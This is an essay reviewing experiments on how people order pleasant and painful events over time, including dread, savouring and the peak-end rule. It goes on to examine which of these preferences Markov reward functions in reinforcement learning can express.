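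When people scheduled their massages was almost unrelated to when they scheduled their headaches, with correlations of 0.03 among the jurors and 0.05 among the students. If a single discount rate governed both decisions, the people who took their massages early would also have put off their headaches. Experience of the event mattered more. Students who had already had a professional massage put 6.0 of their 20 massages in the first year, compared with 4.1 for those who had not. Frederick and Loewenstein suggest that people who love massages tire of them less easily, and so have less reason to spread them out.

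### Asking for a price

Frederick and Loewenstein expected that asking for prices would make people think of interest and lost opportunities, and so reduce any preference for improvement. They told 181 Princeton undergraduates that one laboratory would pay them $2,000 now and $1,000 in a year for taking part in a medical study. A second laboratory would pay $1,000 now, and the students named the payment in a year that would make the two offers equally good. Anyone whose preference for improvement outweighed their impatience should have named less than $2,000. Only four did, and the average answer was $2,711.

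They also repeated the question about French and Greek dinners with 340 people. Of those who said which order they preferred, 51% put the French dinner second. Of those who said which order they would pay more for, only 37% put it second. When 140 Princeton students answered both questions, 131 gave the same answer to each, and about two-thirds favoured having the French dinner first. The order of the questions still mattered. When the price question came first, 76% would pay more to have the French dinner first, compared with 56% when the preference question came first.

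The pattern was similar for unpleasant tasks. Students considered a three-day experiment in which they would get an electric shock and give a blood sample on one day, hold a hand in ice water on another, and count the word "the" in a novel on the remaining day. Of 131 who chose an order, 73% wanted the worst task first and the dullest last. But two other groups asked for no less money to do the tasks in that order than in reverse. When 150 students priced both orders, 65% gave the same price for each.

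The largest reversal involved ketchup. Frederick and Loewenstein asked 242 people waiting for the Fourth of July fireworks in Boston to imagine eating three fluid ounces of ketchup for a researcher who would pay them that day. Of those who chose when to eat it, 81% chose that day over the next day or three months later. Of those who named a price for each date, only 14% asked for less money to eat it that day than later.

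Dread does sometimes show up in prices, however. In the hamster cage question, respondents were also asked for a price and promised immediate payment, but they gave higher prices for the later date. Frederick and Loewenstein's account does not explain the difference. Their survey also gives some reason to doubt that choosing to eat the ketchup the same day was a mistake. People who made that choice averaged 4.8 on the survey's ten-item reasoning test, compared with 3.4 for those who chose to wait.

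Predictions of enjoyment can differ from choices too. Frederick and Loewenstein describe a 1999 study by Christopher Hsee that compared a rising series of four dinners, worth $20, $27, $38 and $50, with a declining series worth $10 more in total. Although 68% of respondents expected the rising series to be the better experience, 51% chose the declining one.

### Nine reasons to care about order

Frederick and Loewenstein conclude that there is no single taste for improvement for surveys to measure. They list nine reasons for caring about the order of a series and argue that each way of asking the question brings some of them to mind and suppresses others. They group the reasons by the type of series each reason supports, but the reasons also differ in kind.

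| Reason | Favours | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Savouring and dread | Rising | Feeling |
| Contrast with what came before | Rising | Feeling |
| Expecting the trend to continue | Rising | Belief |
| Doubt that later outcomes will happen | Falling | Belief |
| Expecting to put early gains to good use | Falling | Belief |
| Caring less about later well-being | Falling | Value |
| Enjoying each extra helping less | Flat | Feeling |
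| Fairness between present and future selves | Flat | Value |
| Dividing things equally | Flat | Rule of thumb |

A preference that rests on a belief can disappear when the belief changes. Someone choosing between salaries of 2, 3, 4 and 4, 3, 2 might pick the first because they want more money and assume it would pay 5 next, while the second would pay 1. They would have no reason to favour the rising salary if both paid the same from then on. Survey writers often tell respondents not to extrapolate, but Frederick and Loewenstein doubt that everyone obeys. Duffy and colleagues tried to prevent extrapolation by stating that payments would be the same under every plan from the seventh year on.

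Feelings are harder to dismiss, although people can be wrong about what they will feel, including how contrast with one experience will affect their enjoyment of another. Frederick and Loewenstein think it unlikely that anyone enjoying a French dinner compares it with a meal eaten at home a month before. They cite an experiment by Nathan Novemsky and Rebecca Ratner, whose participants ate two jelly beans in a row and expected contrast with the first to affect their enjoyment of the second, but it did not.

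Equal division is hard to interpret because people may choose it for good reasons or for none. Someone who spreads massages evenly over time may tire of them quickly, want to be fair to their future self, or just want to finish the questionnaire. These three people would react differently to an offer of five massages in one month.

The list also helps explain why the headache and massage allocations were unrelated. Dread leads people to schedule headaches sooner, while the difficulty of coping with several at once leads people to space them out. Neither motive has much to do with how soon someone tires of massages.

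### Why dread outweighs savouring

In these surveys, people are much more willing to bring a bad event forward than to postpone a good one. In *Waiting is painful* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2022), 329 Chinese students chose whether to gain a sum of money now or the same sum later, and made the same choice for losses. On average, they took the later gain in 4.9% of questions and the immediate loss in 41%. In a second survey, of 194 students, more than 60% chose to suffer a hornet sting, a public embarrassment, expulsion from a club or a poor performance in a competition now rather than later.

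The size of a loss affects when people prefer to take it. When Sun and colleagues asked 259 students to mark when in the coming year they would rather lose a sum of money, 46% chose to lose 10 yuan immediately but only 11% chose to lose 10,000 yuan immediately. Consistent with this, Harris (2012) reports in *Feelings of dread and intertemporal choice* that most people postponed losses of money and property. For pain, embarrassment and social rejection, many of her participants wanted the experience immediately, while others put it off for as long as they could. Participants' timing for one kind of bad event was related to their timing for others, but not to their timing for rewards.

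Harris also separated dread from the wish to get something over with. In one study, the date of a painful vaccination was fixed and people chose when to find out how painful it would be. Most preferred to learn just before the injection. Since this choice could not change when the pain came, they probably waited so that they would spend less time dreading it. In another study, people chose the earlier of two losses when it could happen immediately, which would avoid dread altogether, but the later one when both were in the future.

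Hardisty's dissertation reports a study, conducted with Shane Frederick and Elke Weber, that measured feelings about waiting more directly. In it, 169 American adults considered ten good events and ten bad ones at delays from three days to five years, and rated how they would feel while waiting from −100 (strong dislike) to +100 (strong enjoyment). The average was +18 for good events and −45 for bad ones. A free holiday scored +28, winning the lottery +6, a painful dental procedure −53 and twenty electric shocks −58. For all 20 events, people who found the wait more pleasant, or less unpleasant, were more willing to delay the event.

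Dread did not always make people want to get a bad event over with. People rated the wait for a leg amputation as the worst, at −63, but amputation was also the event they most wanted to postpone. Loewenstein predicted this pattern for lasting harms.

One explanation for the asymmetry is that waiting for something good is partly unpleasant. Hardisty and Weber argue this in *Impatience and Savoring vs. Dread* (2020), drawing on three main studies and twelve supplementary ones. People enjoy imagining a good event but dislike waiting for it, so the two feelings partly cancel out. With a bad event, they dislike both imagining it and waiting for it. Hardisty told Medical Xpress (2020) that someone booking a holiday enjoys it in advance but also compares it with their present situation, which spoils some of the pleasure.

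Loss aversion is another possible explanation. If losing $50 hurts more than gaining $50 pleases, people should dread the loss more than they savour the gain, even if waiting has no special effect. To test this, Hardisty and colleagues offered 62 people pairs of one good and one bad event, and picked out the 128 pairs that people were unsure whether to accept, since the two events in those pairs should have been about equally strong. The wait for the good event still averaged +24 and the wait for the bad one −57. Molouki, Hardisty and Caruso reach a similar conclusion in *The Sign Effect in Past and Future Discounting*. In six studies, 1,077 participants discounted gains more than losses, but the difference was larger for future events than for past ones. Loss aversion alone doesn't explain why the difference would depend on whether the event has already happened.

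Loss aversion may still contribute. In *Asymmetric Anticipatory Emotions and Economic Preferences*, Dawson and Johnson (2026) model it separately from what they call dread aversion, the extra effect of dread itself. They used a national British survey to compare people's happiness with their expectations about their finances. According to PsyPost's *The psychology behind why we pay to avoid uncertainty*, expecting a loss had more than six times the effect of expecting a gain, while the gap was much smaller for past losses and gains.

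### From imagined choices to real ones

Duffy and colleagues acknowledge that critics distrust unpaid answers, but cite a 2002 study by Matthew Johnson and Warren Bickel that found no significant difference between how people discount real and hypothetical money. That result supports the use of hypothetical questions about single gains of money, but the study did not test whether people who say they would eat nine mealworms today would actually do it. Duffy and colleagues also point out that wages tend to rise faster than productivity, and argue that this could hardly last unless workers liked rising pay. But employers may have their own reasons to defer pay, such as encouraging staff to stay.

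Careless answers are another problem. Across the three main studies in Hardisty's paper on dread, the researchers excluded about a third of participants for failing an attention check. The early surveys report no such check. Random answers push the result of a two-way choice towards 50%, and several of the most quoted figures are close to that, including the 52% for the aunt and the 57% for the Greek and French dinners. Random answers cannot easily explain the 90% who wanted to see the aunt first or the 83% who wanted a rising salary.

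The form of the question also matters for reward learning, where people usually compare two finished clips or responses. The surveys that found the strongest preference for improvement used the same format. If Frederick and Loewenstein are right, an algorithm that learned from such comparisons might infer that people prefer rising series, even if the same people would choose a flat series when building one themselves.

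## Real pain, real rewards and reported feelings

Many people still want pain sooner when the pain is real, and some accept more pain to shorten the wait. The experiments also show that people differ widely, and that memory has a separate effect on choices, which an observer who sees only the choices could mistake for dread.

### Choosing between real shocks

In *Dread and the Disvalue of Future Pain* (2013), Story, Vlaev and colleagues had 35 people in London choose repeatedly between electric shocks to the back of the hand. They first set the current so that each person rated the fastest burst of shocks at about 6 out of 10, where 10 was intolerable. Every trial ended with a five-second burst, which averaged two shocks unless an earlier choice had made it worse. On about half of the trials, participants chose between two of these worse bursts, such as nine extra shocks five trials later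 or four extra shocks thirty trials later. The longest waits were about 15 minutes, and participants always got the burst they chose.

Each person made 190 choices. The sooner burst had more shocks in half of them and the later burst had more in the rest, so anyone who cared only about the number of shocks would have picked the later burst half the time. Excluding two people who barely found the shocks painful, participants picked the later burst 29% of the time and the burst with more shocks 33% of the time.

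The 33% is an average of two very different situations. Combined with the 29%, it implies that people chose the larger pain slightly more than half the time when it came sooner, but only about one time in eight when it came later.

Eight of the 33 participants always chose the sooner burst, however many extra shocks it contained. Of the other 25, 12 leaned towards sooner pain and 4 towards later pain. Another 7 ignored the timing and picked the smaller burst 88% of the time. The last 2 wanted the pain sooner when the two dates were close together, but later when they were far apart. A single dread parameter fitted to the whole group would describe few of these people well.

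Describing the choice in terms of relief also weakened the preference for sooner pain, but did not reverse it. In one session, participants saw the number of shocks above the usual two, and in the other they saw the same options described as the number of shocks spared from a maximum of fourteen. People chose the sooner burst 74% of the time with the first wording and 67% with the second. Nearly all of the change came from people who dreaded the shocks, and nobody in the group that ignored timing changed significantly.

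### How dread grows with the wait

Story and colleagues also asked 30 people to make 70 choices each about when to have an imaginary dental appointment, which could be today or up to 237 days away. They described the pain as a percentage of the worst imaginable dental pain and told participants the timing would not affect their teeth. People chose the later appointment 38% of the time. Half leaned towards the sooner date, three towards the later one, and the rest had no significant preference.

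To see how dread builds up, the researchers fitted seven models to the choices in each experiment, using the same logistic choice rule as reward learning. In five of the models, the burden of a future pain is the discounted pain plus the dread that comes before it. The table shows how much worse each model scored than the best one on the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Statisticians usually treat a gap of 10 as very strong evidence for the better-scoring model.

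| Dread while waiting | Real shocks | Imaginary dentist |
|---|---|---|
| Rises towards the pain, not discounted | Best | Best |
| Rises towards the pain, discounted at the same rate as the pain | 93 | 126 |
| Rises towards the pain, discounted at its own rate | 150 | 143 |
| Constant at every moment, not discounted | 299 | 79 |
| One fixed cost for any wait | 620 | 382 |
| None, and timing does not matter | 988 | 755 |
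| None, and later pain counts for less | 1,112 | 748 |

The two models without dread did far worse than the others. The model with constant dread did better, but it implies that total dread grows in proportion to the wait, so even a slight pain would become unbearable to anticipate if it were far enough away. But in the shock experiment, the preference for sooner pain grew stronger only until the gap between the dates reached about 20 trials, then levelled off.

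The winning model produces this levelling off. In it, dread at any moment is a fixed fraction of the discounted value of the coming pain. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 per period and the fraction is 0.2. A pain that counts as 1 today has a total burden of 1.33 if it is five periods away, 1.52 if it is ten away and 1.70 if it is twenty away. The burden never exceeds 1.8, because dread felt very far in advance adds almost nothing.

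Story and colleagues present this as support for Loewenstein's model. But in continuous time, their winning model is the same equation as Tannira and Bettencourt's simpler formula. Tannira and Bettencourt assume that dread stays constant and discount it, while Story and colleagues assume that dread rises and do not discount it. The two totals depend on the delay in the same way, so researchers cannot use choices made in advance between two dates to distinguish the models.

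In Loewenstein's full model, dread both rises and is discounted, so pain is worst at some intermediate date. Only the two people who reversed their preference fit that pattern, and even for them the full model did just two points better than the winning model. Nobody in the dental experiment reversed their preference. The behaviour in Loewenstein's example of the dentist's reminder card was therefore rare in these two samples.

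Physiological evidence does support the idea that dread rises as pain approaches. Story and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people knew when a shock would come, and their heart rate and skin conductance rose roughly exponentially just before it.

When participants made each choice, they were already waiting for shocks from earlier ones. The models rely on the untested assumption that the dread of separate shocks adds up, so that earlier choices don't affect later ones. This is again an assumption of separability, applied to dread instead of outcomes.

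### What happens during the wait

A preference for sooner pain could come from a rule of thumb, such as getting unpleasant things done first, without any unpleasant feeling in the meantime. Brain scans give some reason to think it isn't only a rule of thumb. For *Neurobiological substrates of dread* (2006), Gregory Berns and colleagues scanned people who were waiting for a shock. Some participants dreaded the wait so much that they preferred a stronger shock sooner to a weaker one later. Even when there was no choice to make, activity in the rear part of the brain's pain network built up at a different rate in these people than in those with milder dread. A scan cannot measure how unpleasant the wait felt, but the result is hard to explain if dread exists only at the moment of choice.

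*Dread of uncertain pain* (Huang, Shang and colleagues, 2017) measured how much uncertainty adds to people's anxiety as they wait for a possible shock. It analysed data from 17 young men, who saw one of three symbols on each trial. One symbol meant a shock was certain, another meant there would be no shock, and a question mark meant a 50% chance of a shock. After each trial, the men rated how anxious they had felt while waiting, from 0 to 100.

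| Symbol | Shock came | No shock came |
|---|---|---|
| Shock certain | 61 | – |
| Even chance | 65 | 64 |
| No shock | – | 15 |

A 50% chance of a shock made the men slightly more anxious than a certain shock. If they had always known in advance whether a shock was coming, with shocks on half of the trials, their average anxiety rating would have been about 38 instead of 64. In Caplin and Leahy's terms, uncertainty upset these men so much that they would have been better off with a test that resolved it. The brain recordings were less clear. An early response, about a fifth of a second after the symbol appeared, was larger for the question mark than for the certain shock, but only at electrodes towards the back of the head.

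### Looking forward to a reward

Savouring is harder to study in a laboratory, because participants can't enjoy money at the moment they receive it. In *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice*, Iigaya, Story and colleagues (2016) instead showed erotic pictures to heterosexual men. On each trial, a man had a 50% chance of seeing a picture after a wait. He could find out immediately whether it was coming, or wait without knowing. His choice did not affect the chance or the length of the wait, so on the standard theory he had no reason to prefer one option to the other.

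The 14 participants in the first experiment showed no clear preference when the wait was 2.5 or 7.5 seconds, but they preferred early news when it was 20 or 40 seconds. In a second experiment, which mixed the delays at random, 31 men also showed no clear preference at delays up to 10 seconds and preferred early news at 20 and 40 seconds.

Savouring alone does not predict this. With early news, a man savours the picture fully on half the trials and not at all on the rest, while without it he savours a 50% chance on every trial. If savouring is proportional to the chance of seeing the picture, he savours the same amount on average either way.

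Iigaya and colleagues therefore assume that surprise strengthens anticipation for the rest of the wait. A man who had an even chance of seeing a picture is pleasantly surprised to learn that he will see it, so he savours it more than if he had always known it was coming. Bad news is also a surprise, and in the fitted model the men dreaded the lack of a picture about as strongly as they savoured the picture. But the dread came mostly in the last few seconds and the savouring lasted longer, so early news was more attractive when the wait was long.

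The statistical support is stronger for the surprise effect than for savouring alone. The full model scored 2,583, where lower is better. A model with savouring and dread but no surprise scored 2,659, worse than the 2,598 of an ordinary learning model with no anticipation. The men gave up nothing to get the news, so the experiment can't show how much they valued savouring.

Pigeons have given up food to find out sooner whether they would be fed. In earlier experiments that Iigaya and colleagues reanalyse, birds could choose a guaranteed meal or a 50% chance of one, with a signal right after the choice to show whether the food was coming. When the wait for food was long enough, some birds increasingly chose the 50% chance. There were only four birds, and their choices differed a lot.

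In *The value of what's to come*, Iigaya, Hauser and colleagues (2020) repeated the task with 39 people in a brain scanner and varied the chance of a picture from 5% to 95%. People again preferred early news more strongly when the wait was longer. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, tracked the model's estimate of the value of looking forward to the picture more closely than it tracked the expected value of the picture itself. Part of the midbrain responded to how much the news changed expectations. The hippocampus, which helps people remember the past and imagine the future, appeared to connect these two regions.

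The role of the hippocampus fits Loewenstein's idea that savouring depends on how vividly a person can imagine an event. However, Iigaya and colleagues say that their model does not specify the psychological source of the value of anticipation. The brain activity matches a quantity inferred from choices, and that quantity need not be a pleasant feeling.

### A better ending

People may also choose more pain even when it doesn't shorten the wait. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 male students hold one hand in painfully cold water twice. The short trial was 60 seconds at 14°C. The long trial added 30 seconds in which the water slowly warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant but less painful for most of the students. Half did the long trial first. When the students then chose which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the long one.

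The students used a dial to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds the average was about 8.4 in both trials, and it fell by 2.65 over the long trial's extra half minute. Among the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11 split almost evenly. When the researchers repeated the experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial, so the dial did not cause the result.

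Kahneman and colleagues explain this with the peak-end rule, under which people judge a past episode by roughly the average of its worst and last moments and give little weight to how long it lasted. In an earlier study by Carol Varey and Kahneman, people read discomfort ratings supposedly given by someone else every five minutes. They judged the series 2, 5, 8 to be worse than 2, 5, 8, 4. The second series adds discomfort to the first, raising the total from 15 to 19, but its peak-end average is 6 rather than 8. Across all the series, peak and end explained 94% of the variation in judgements, and adding duration explained only another 3%.

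The rule also holds for pleasant experiences. In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) showed 32 people film clips of scenes ranging from penguins at play to an amputation. Some clips were three times as long as others. Viewers' ratings at the best or worst moment and at the end predicted their overall judgement, and the clip's length had no separate effect.

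Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman asked patients to rate their pain every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. The procedures lasted from 4 to 69 minutes. The worst and final ratings predicted how patients judged the procedure straight afterwards and a month later, but its length did not. Doctors and nurses who had not seen the ratings judged the patients' discomfort in the same way.

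The first colonoscopy study was observational, so it could not show that changing the ending would change the memory. Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Kahneman tested this in a randomised trial published in 2003. For some patients, the doctor briefly left the tip of the instrument in place at the end, which prolonged the procedure but made its last moments less painful. Those patients remembered the whole examination as somewhat less unpleasant.

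Dread cannot explain the choice in the cold-water study. The next trial was due to start at the same time whichever one the students picked, so choosing the long trial did not shorten the wait. If anything, students who dreaded the water should have preferred the short trial. Story and colleagues' participants knew the number of shocks and the date of each option, and they usually got a shorter wait when they accepted more pain. The students in the cold-water study gained at most a better memory of the trial, and Kahneman and colleagues found no sign that they wanted that memory for its own sake.

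Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake. They doubt that anyone whose hand had been in the water for 60 seconds would refuse a dry towel and choose another 30 seconds of discomfort. They also argue that the students knew which trial was longer but did not use the information. This second claim is weaker than it sounds, because only 17 of the 32 students correctly identified the longer trial. Nine reported no difference, and six thought the long trial was the shorter one.

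### When choosers get what they choose

The students never had the third trial. Andrade and Hackenberg (2012) point out in *Saving the Best for Last?* that experiments with real noises, temperatures or pressures usually let people experience each series and then rate or choose one, but rarely give them the series they chose. Animals can't answer a questionnaire, so experiments with them have to actually deliver the outcomes.

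Blanchard, Wolfe and colleagues (2014), in *Biases in preferences for sequences of outcomes in monkeys*, gave three rhesus monkeys five squirts of juice, half a second apart. Each monkey then chose between repeating that series and getting a familiar series of five equal squirts, and received its choice immediately. By varying the size of the equal squirts, the researchers estimated how much each series was worth to the monkeys.

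The monkeys valued the rising series 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 more than five squirts of 3.2, and more than the falling series 6, 4, 3, 2, 1, although all three contained the same amount of juice. They valued a single large squirt more the later it came. Adding a small squirt to the end could lower the value of a series, much as adding the warmer half minute improved the memory of the cold water. The monkeys gave extra weight to the largest squirt only when they had to wait four seconds before choosing.

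These results look more like an effect of memory than of savouring. Each series lasted only a few seconds, and the last squirt was freshest in the monkey's memory when it chose. A preference for improvement over such a short period need not extend to a month of dinners. But the monkeys preferred rising series even when they received what they chose on trial after trial, so the preference isn't limited to answers to hypothetical questions.

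Andrade and Hackenberg's own experiments appear to show the opposite. Four pigeons chose between series of four tokens that appeared over 60 seconds, and they could exchange the tokens for food. People did a similar task over 120 seconds, exchanging their tokens for clips from popular television programmes. All the tokens were worth the same, and the series differed only in when the tokens appeared.

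| Series | Pigeons: seconds until each token | People: seconds until each token |
|---|---|---|
| "Worsening" | 5, 15, 30, 60 | 10, 30, 60, 120 |
| Steady | 15, 30, 45, 60 | 30, 60, 90, 120 |
| "Improving" | 30, 45, 55, 60 | 60, 90, 110, 120 |

Both pigeons and people generally preferred the series with the shortest wait for the first token, the "worsening" one, when they could exchange each token as soon as it arrived. A standard model of animal choice predicts this. It divides the value of each reward by 1 + kD, where D is the delay and k measures impatience, and adds up the results. With k set to 1, the pigeons' "worsening" series is worth 0.28, with 60% of that coming from the first token, and the other two series are worth 0.13 and 0.09. The choices fitted this model less well when participants had to save all four tokens and exchange them at the end.

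The labels "improving" and "worsening" make Andrade and Hackenberg's results seem to conflict with the monkey experiment more than they do. In their "improving" series, the gaps between rewards get shorter, but the first three rewards all arrive later than in the "worsening" series. Someone can prefer improvement without being willing to wait longer for rewards of the same size. The monkey experiment tested order more cleanly, because the squirts always came at the same times and only the order of their sizes changed.

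Andrade and Hackenberg gave people questionnaires at the end of the experiment. The answers resembled those in earlier surveys but had no straightforward relation to the same people's choices in the experiment. A person's answers about dinners may therefore be of little use in predicting how they will choose between video clips. The mismatch does not show that people misreport their preferences, because the questions and the experiment differed in the type of reward, the timescale and the number of choices.

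*Save the best for last II* compares hypothetical and real outcomes more directly. College students ranked kinds of outcomes much the same way whether the outcomes were real or hypothetical, but the order in which they wanted them varied more. Hypothetical questions may therefore be a better guide to what people like than to when they want it.

### Outside the laboratory

Laboratory waits last seconds or minutes, while the waits that matter most to people can last years. Survey data cover these longer periods but cannot isolate causes as well as experiments can. In a study published in January 2026, Dawson and Johnson compared dread with savouring and found that people whose dread outweighs their savouring by more tend to avoid risks and be more impatient.

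Dawson and Johnson attribute both tendencies to dread. Anyone facing a risky prospect worries about what could go wrong while they wait, so a longer wait means more worry. People who feel dread strongly can reduce it by avoiding the risk or by settling the matter sooner. Dread may therefore make people look less patient under uncertainty, whereas in Loewenstein's model, dread of a certain loss makes them look more patient than they are.

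Dawson and Johnson describe their evidence for this explanation as suggestive. Someone who expects to be worse off next year may already be ill or short of work, and either could lower their happiness now even if they feel no dread. A survey can also link impatience to dread without showing that one causes the other.

People can also control what they have to think about by choosing whether to take a medical test. Huntington's disease is an incurable, fatal brain disease that usually begins in middle age. Each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it, and a genetic test can show with near certainty whether they have. Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey found in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (2013) that few people at risk take the test before they have symptoms, even though it costs little.

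Caplin and Leahy's theory allows for this if people find uncertainty tolerable enough. The men in Huang and colleagues' experiment reported the opposite pattern, but they were waiting about a second for a shock. People at risk of Huntington's may wait decades, and can put the danger out of their minds for much of that time.

Fear of bad news does not explain all of Oster and colleagues' findings. Untested people were optimistic about their health and made decisions about things like retirement as if they did not have the disease, while people who knew they had it behaved quite differently. We would expect someone who accepted a 50% chance of having it, and simply preferred not to know more, to plan somewhere between these two groups.

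Oster and colleagues propose that people choose how hopeful to be. Hope makes the years of waiting more pleasant, but it leads to worse plans, and a test result could destroy it. Consistent with this, people were more likely to take the test when their risk of having the disease was higher, which is when false hope would distort their plans the most.

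## Which of these preferences a reward function can express

No single set of time weights can explain the Harvard students' choices, because a majority wanted the French dinner sooner when it was the only dinner but later when they also had a Greek dinner to schedule.

A reward function is more flexible than a set of weights because it can give each dinner its own reward on each date. Suppose the French dinner earns 10 in the first month and 9 in the second, the Greek dinner earns 5 and 3, and dinner at home earns nothing. A single French dinner is then better in the first month, by 10 to 9. With both dinners, having the Greek one first is better, by 14 to 13. These rewards fit both choices, but only on the odd assumption that a month's delay lowers the value of a Greek dinner more than that of a French one.

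Even this doesn't work when dinner at home replaces the Greek dinner, and Loewenstein and Prelec found the same pattern in that version. Someone who has a French dinner in one month and no plans for the other will presumably eat at home in the other. The single choice and the paired choice therefore describe the same two series in different words, and no function of what happens can rank those series both ways. A designer could add the wording of the question to the agent's state, but would then have to decide which wording applies when the agent books a table.

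### What a Markov reward requires

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which preferences a Markov reward can express. They start from someone who ranks histories, and gambles between histories. The first four conditions are the standard axioms of choice under risk, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two gambles, even if the result is a tie.
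- Transitivity: anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: a preference for A over B survives when both come with the same chance of getting C instead.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Together these guarantee a utility u for whole histories, and the utility of a gamble is the average over its possible outcomes. The fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, concerns time. Write e·A for an event e followed by a history A. For every event e there must be a number γ(e) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B,

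[1/(1 + γ(e))] (e·A) + [γ(e)/(1 + γ(e))] B ~ [1/(1 + γ(e))] (e·B) + [γ(e)/(1 + γ(e))] A

The fractions are probabilities and ~ means "equally good". In terms of utility, this reduces to

u(e·A) − u(e·B) = γ(e)[u(A) − u(B)]

An event can shrink the difference in value between the futures that might follow it, but only by a factor that depends on the event alone. For example, someone might face a coin flip between two holidays, one of which would begin with an extra day of travel. If γ(e) is 1 for that day of travel, they don't care which holiday it is added to.

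Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward can express a set of preferences if and only if all five conditions hold. The utility of a history is then u(e·A) = r(e) + γ(e)u(A), which is the ordinary return with a discount factor that can vary from event to event.

The woman choosing between Italian and Thai food breaks the fifth condition. Let A be Italian tonight, B be Thai tonight and e be Italian last night. Suppose she prefers Italian unless she had it the night before. Then u(A) − u(B) is positive and u(e·A) − u(e·B) is negative, so γ(e) would have to be negative. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had already proposed a simpler condition called memorylessness, which says that adding the same event before two futures never changes which one is better. Bowling and colleagues show that memorylessness is equivalent to the fifth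 condition, except that it allows γ(e) to be larger than 1.

Their theorem also rules out the lobster reversal, in which adding a lobster dinner on the third weekend changes when people want the French one. Let r(F) and γ(F) belong to the French dinner, and r(H) and γ(H) to dinner at home. Having the French dinner on the first weekend instead of the second changes the value by

r(F) + γ(F)r(H) − r(H) − γ(H)r(F)

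The third weekend's utility is multiplied by γ(F)γ(H) in both orders, so it cancels when we compare them. Letting the discount vary by event therefore doesn't help.

Combining the preferences of people with different discount rates causes a similar problem, even if each person is consistent. Suppose an agent adds up the discounted utilities of Ann, whose discount factor is 0.9 a week, and Ben, whose factor is 0.5. A treat worth 6 to Ben this week ranks above one worth 5 to Ann. If four uneventful weeks come first, Ann's treat counts as 3.3 and Ben's as 0.4, so the ranking reverses, which violates memorylessness. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) covers the general case.

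### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues consider three kinds of task a designer might have in mind: a set of acceptable ways to behave, a ranking of ways to behave, and a ranking of histories. For each kind, they prove that in some environments there are tasks no Markov reward can express. One such task is to move on a grid in any direction, as long as the agent always goes the same way. If the state is only the agent's location, the reward for a step cannot depend on whether the agent moved in the same direction on the previous step.

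In another example, the agent must take a different action in each of two states. The dinner equivalent is eating Italian on one night and Thai on the other, in either order. For Italian then Thai to beat Italian twice, Thai must have a higher reward than Italian on the second night, but for Thai then Italian to beat Thai twice, Italian must have the higher reward that night. No reward that depends only on the night and the dinner can do both. If the acceptable plans can have different totals, a reward function can express "anything except Thai twice" by giving Italian the higher reward on both nights.

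To see how common the problem is, Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small environments, most with four states and three actions. Each task was a set of acceptable behaviours. In nearly every setting, some of the 200 tasks had no suitable reward, and fewer tasks had one when the acceptable behaviours were less alike. These results don't measure how often human preferences lack a suitable reward, because the tasks were random. Abel and colleagues also developed an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a given task and environment, or shows that none exists. A task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

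Other ways of stating goals have their own gaps. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 formalisms and concluded that none is both more expressive than the rest and easy to optimise. They also note that many reward-learning methods assume a Markov reward, so these methods inherit its limits regardless of the data they are trained on.

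Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to sentences in a language. The meaning of a reward function is the ranking of behaviours it produces, so a reward of 7 means nothing on its own, and two functions with different numbers can mean the same thing. On this view, a designer should check that reward functions can express a person's preferences before trying to learn which one does.

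### Improvement needs a clock

Designers can often get around these limits by adding information to the state. The preference for improvement in the 1993 model needs very little. The improvement term is half the gap between anticipation and recollection, which for a series of n periods equals

Σ (t − (n + 1)/2) uₜ

Without the spreading term, the value of a series is therefore

Σ [1 + β(t − (n + 1)/2)] uₜ

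This is a weighted sum whose weights rise linearly. With the museum visitors' average β of 0.28, the weights for five weekends are 0.44, 0.72, 1, 1.28 and 1.56. An agent whose state includes the weekend number can receive exactly these rewards without remembering earlier dinners.

The formula works only if the designer knows in advance how long the series will be. Adding a sixth weekend cuts the first weekend's weight from 0.44 to 0.30, possibly after the agent has already received the reward for it. With nine periods, the first weight becomes negative, so the agent would gain by spoiling the first period. Loewenstein and Prelec estimated β from series of five weekends, so the negative weight is a reason not to extend the formula to longer series rather than evidence that people want a bad start.

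Loewenstein and Prelec had proposed a similar limit earlier, in *Negative Time Preference* (1991). They suggested that people apply the preference for improvement only to series with a clear beginning and end, because applying it to everything would require harsh sacrifices today. An assistant that runs for years has no obvious dates on which such a series would begin and end.

### Even spreading needs a running total

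The spreading term compares the person's running total with an even share of the final total. If the final total is known in advance, as when someone is ordering a fixed set of outings, the state only has to include the number of the weekend and the running total. If the final total is still open, the agent can't calculate the even share until the end, so it has to remember what the running total was after each weekend.

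The state must also record whether the person has booked the lobster dinner. After the first weekend, having had the French dinner is further from an even share than having eaten at home, unless the lobster is still to come, in which case having had the French dinner matches the even share exactly. After the second weekend, the distance is the same in both orders, so a reward for the first weekend can produce the reversal if the state includes the booking.

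Remembering only the previous dinner would not be enough, because the reversal also appeared in the survey with extra weekends at home between the restaurant dinners.

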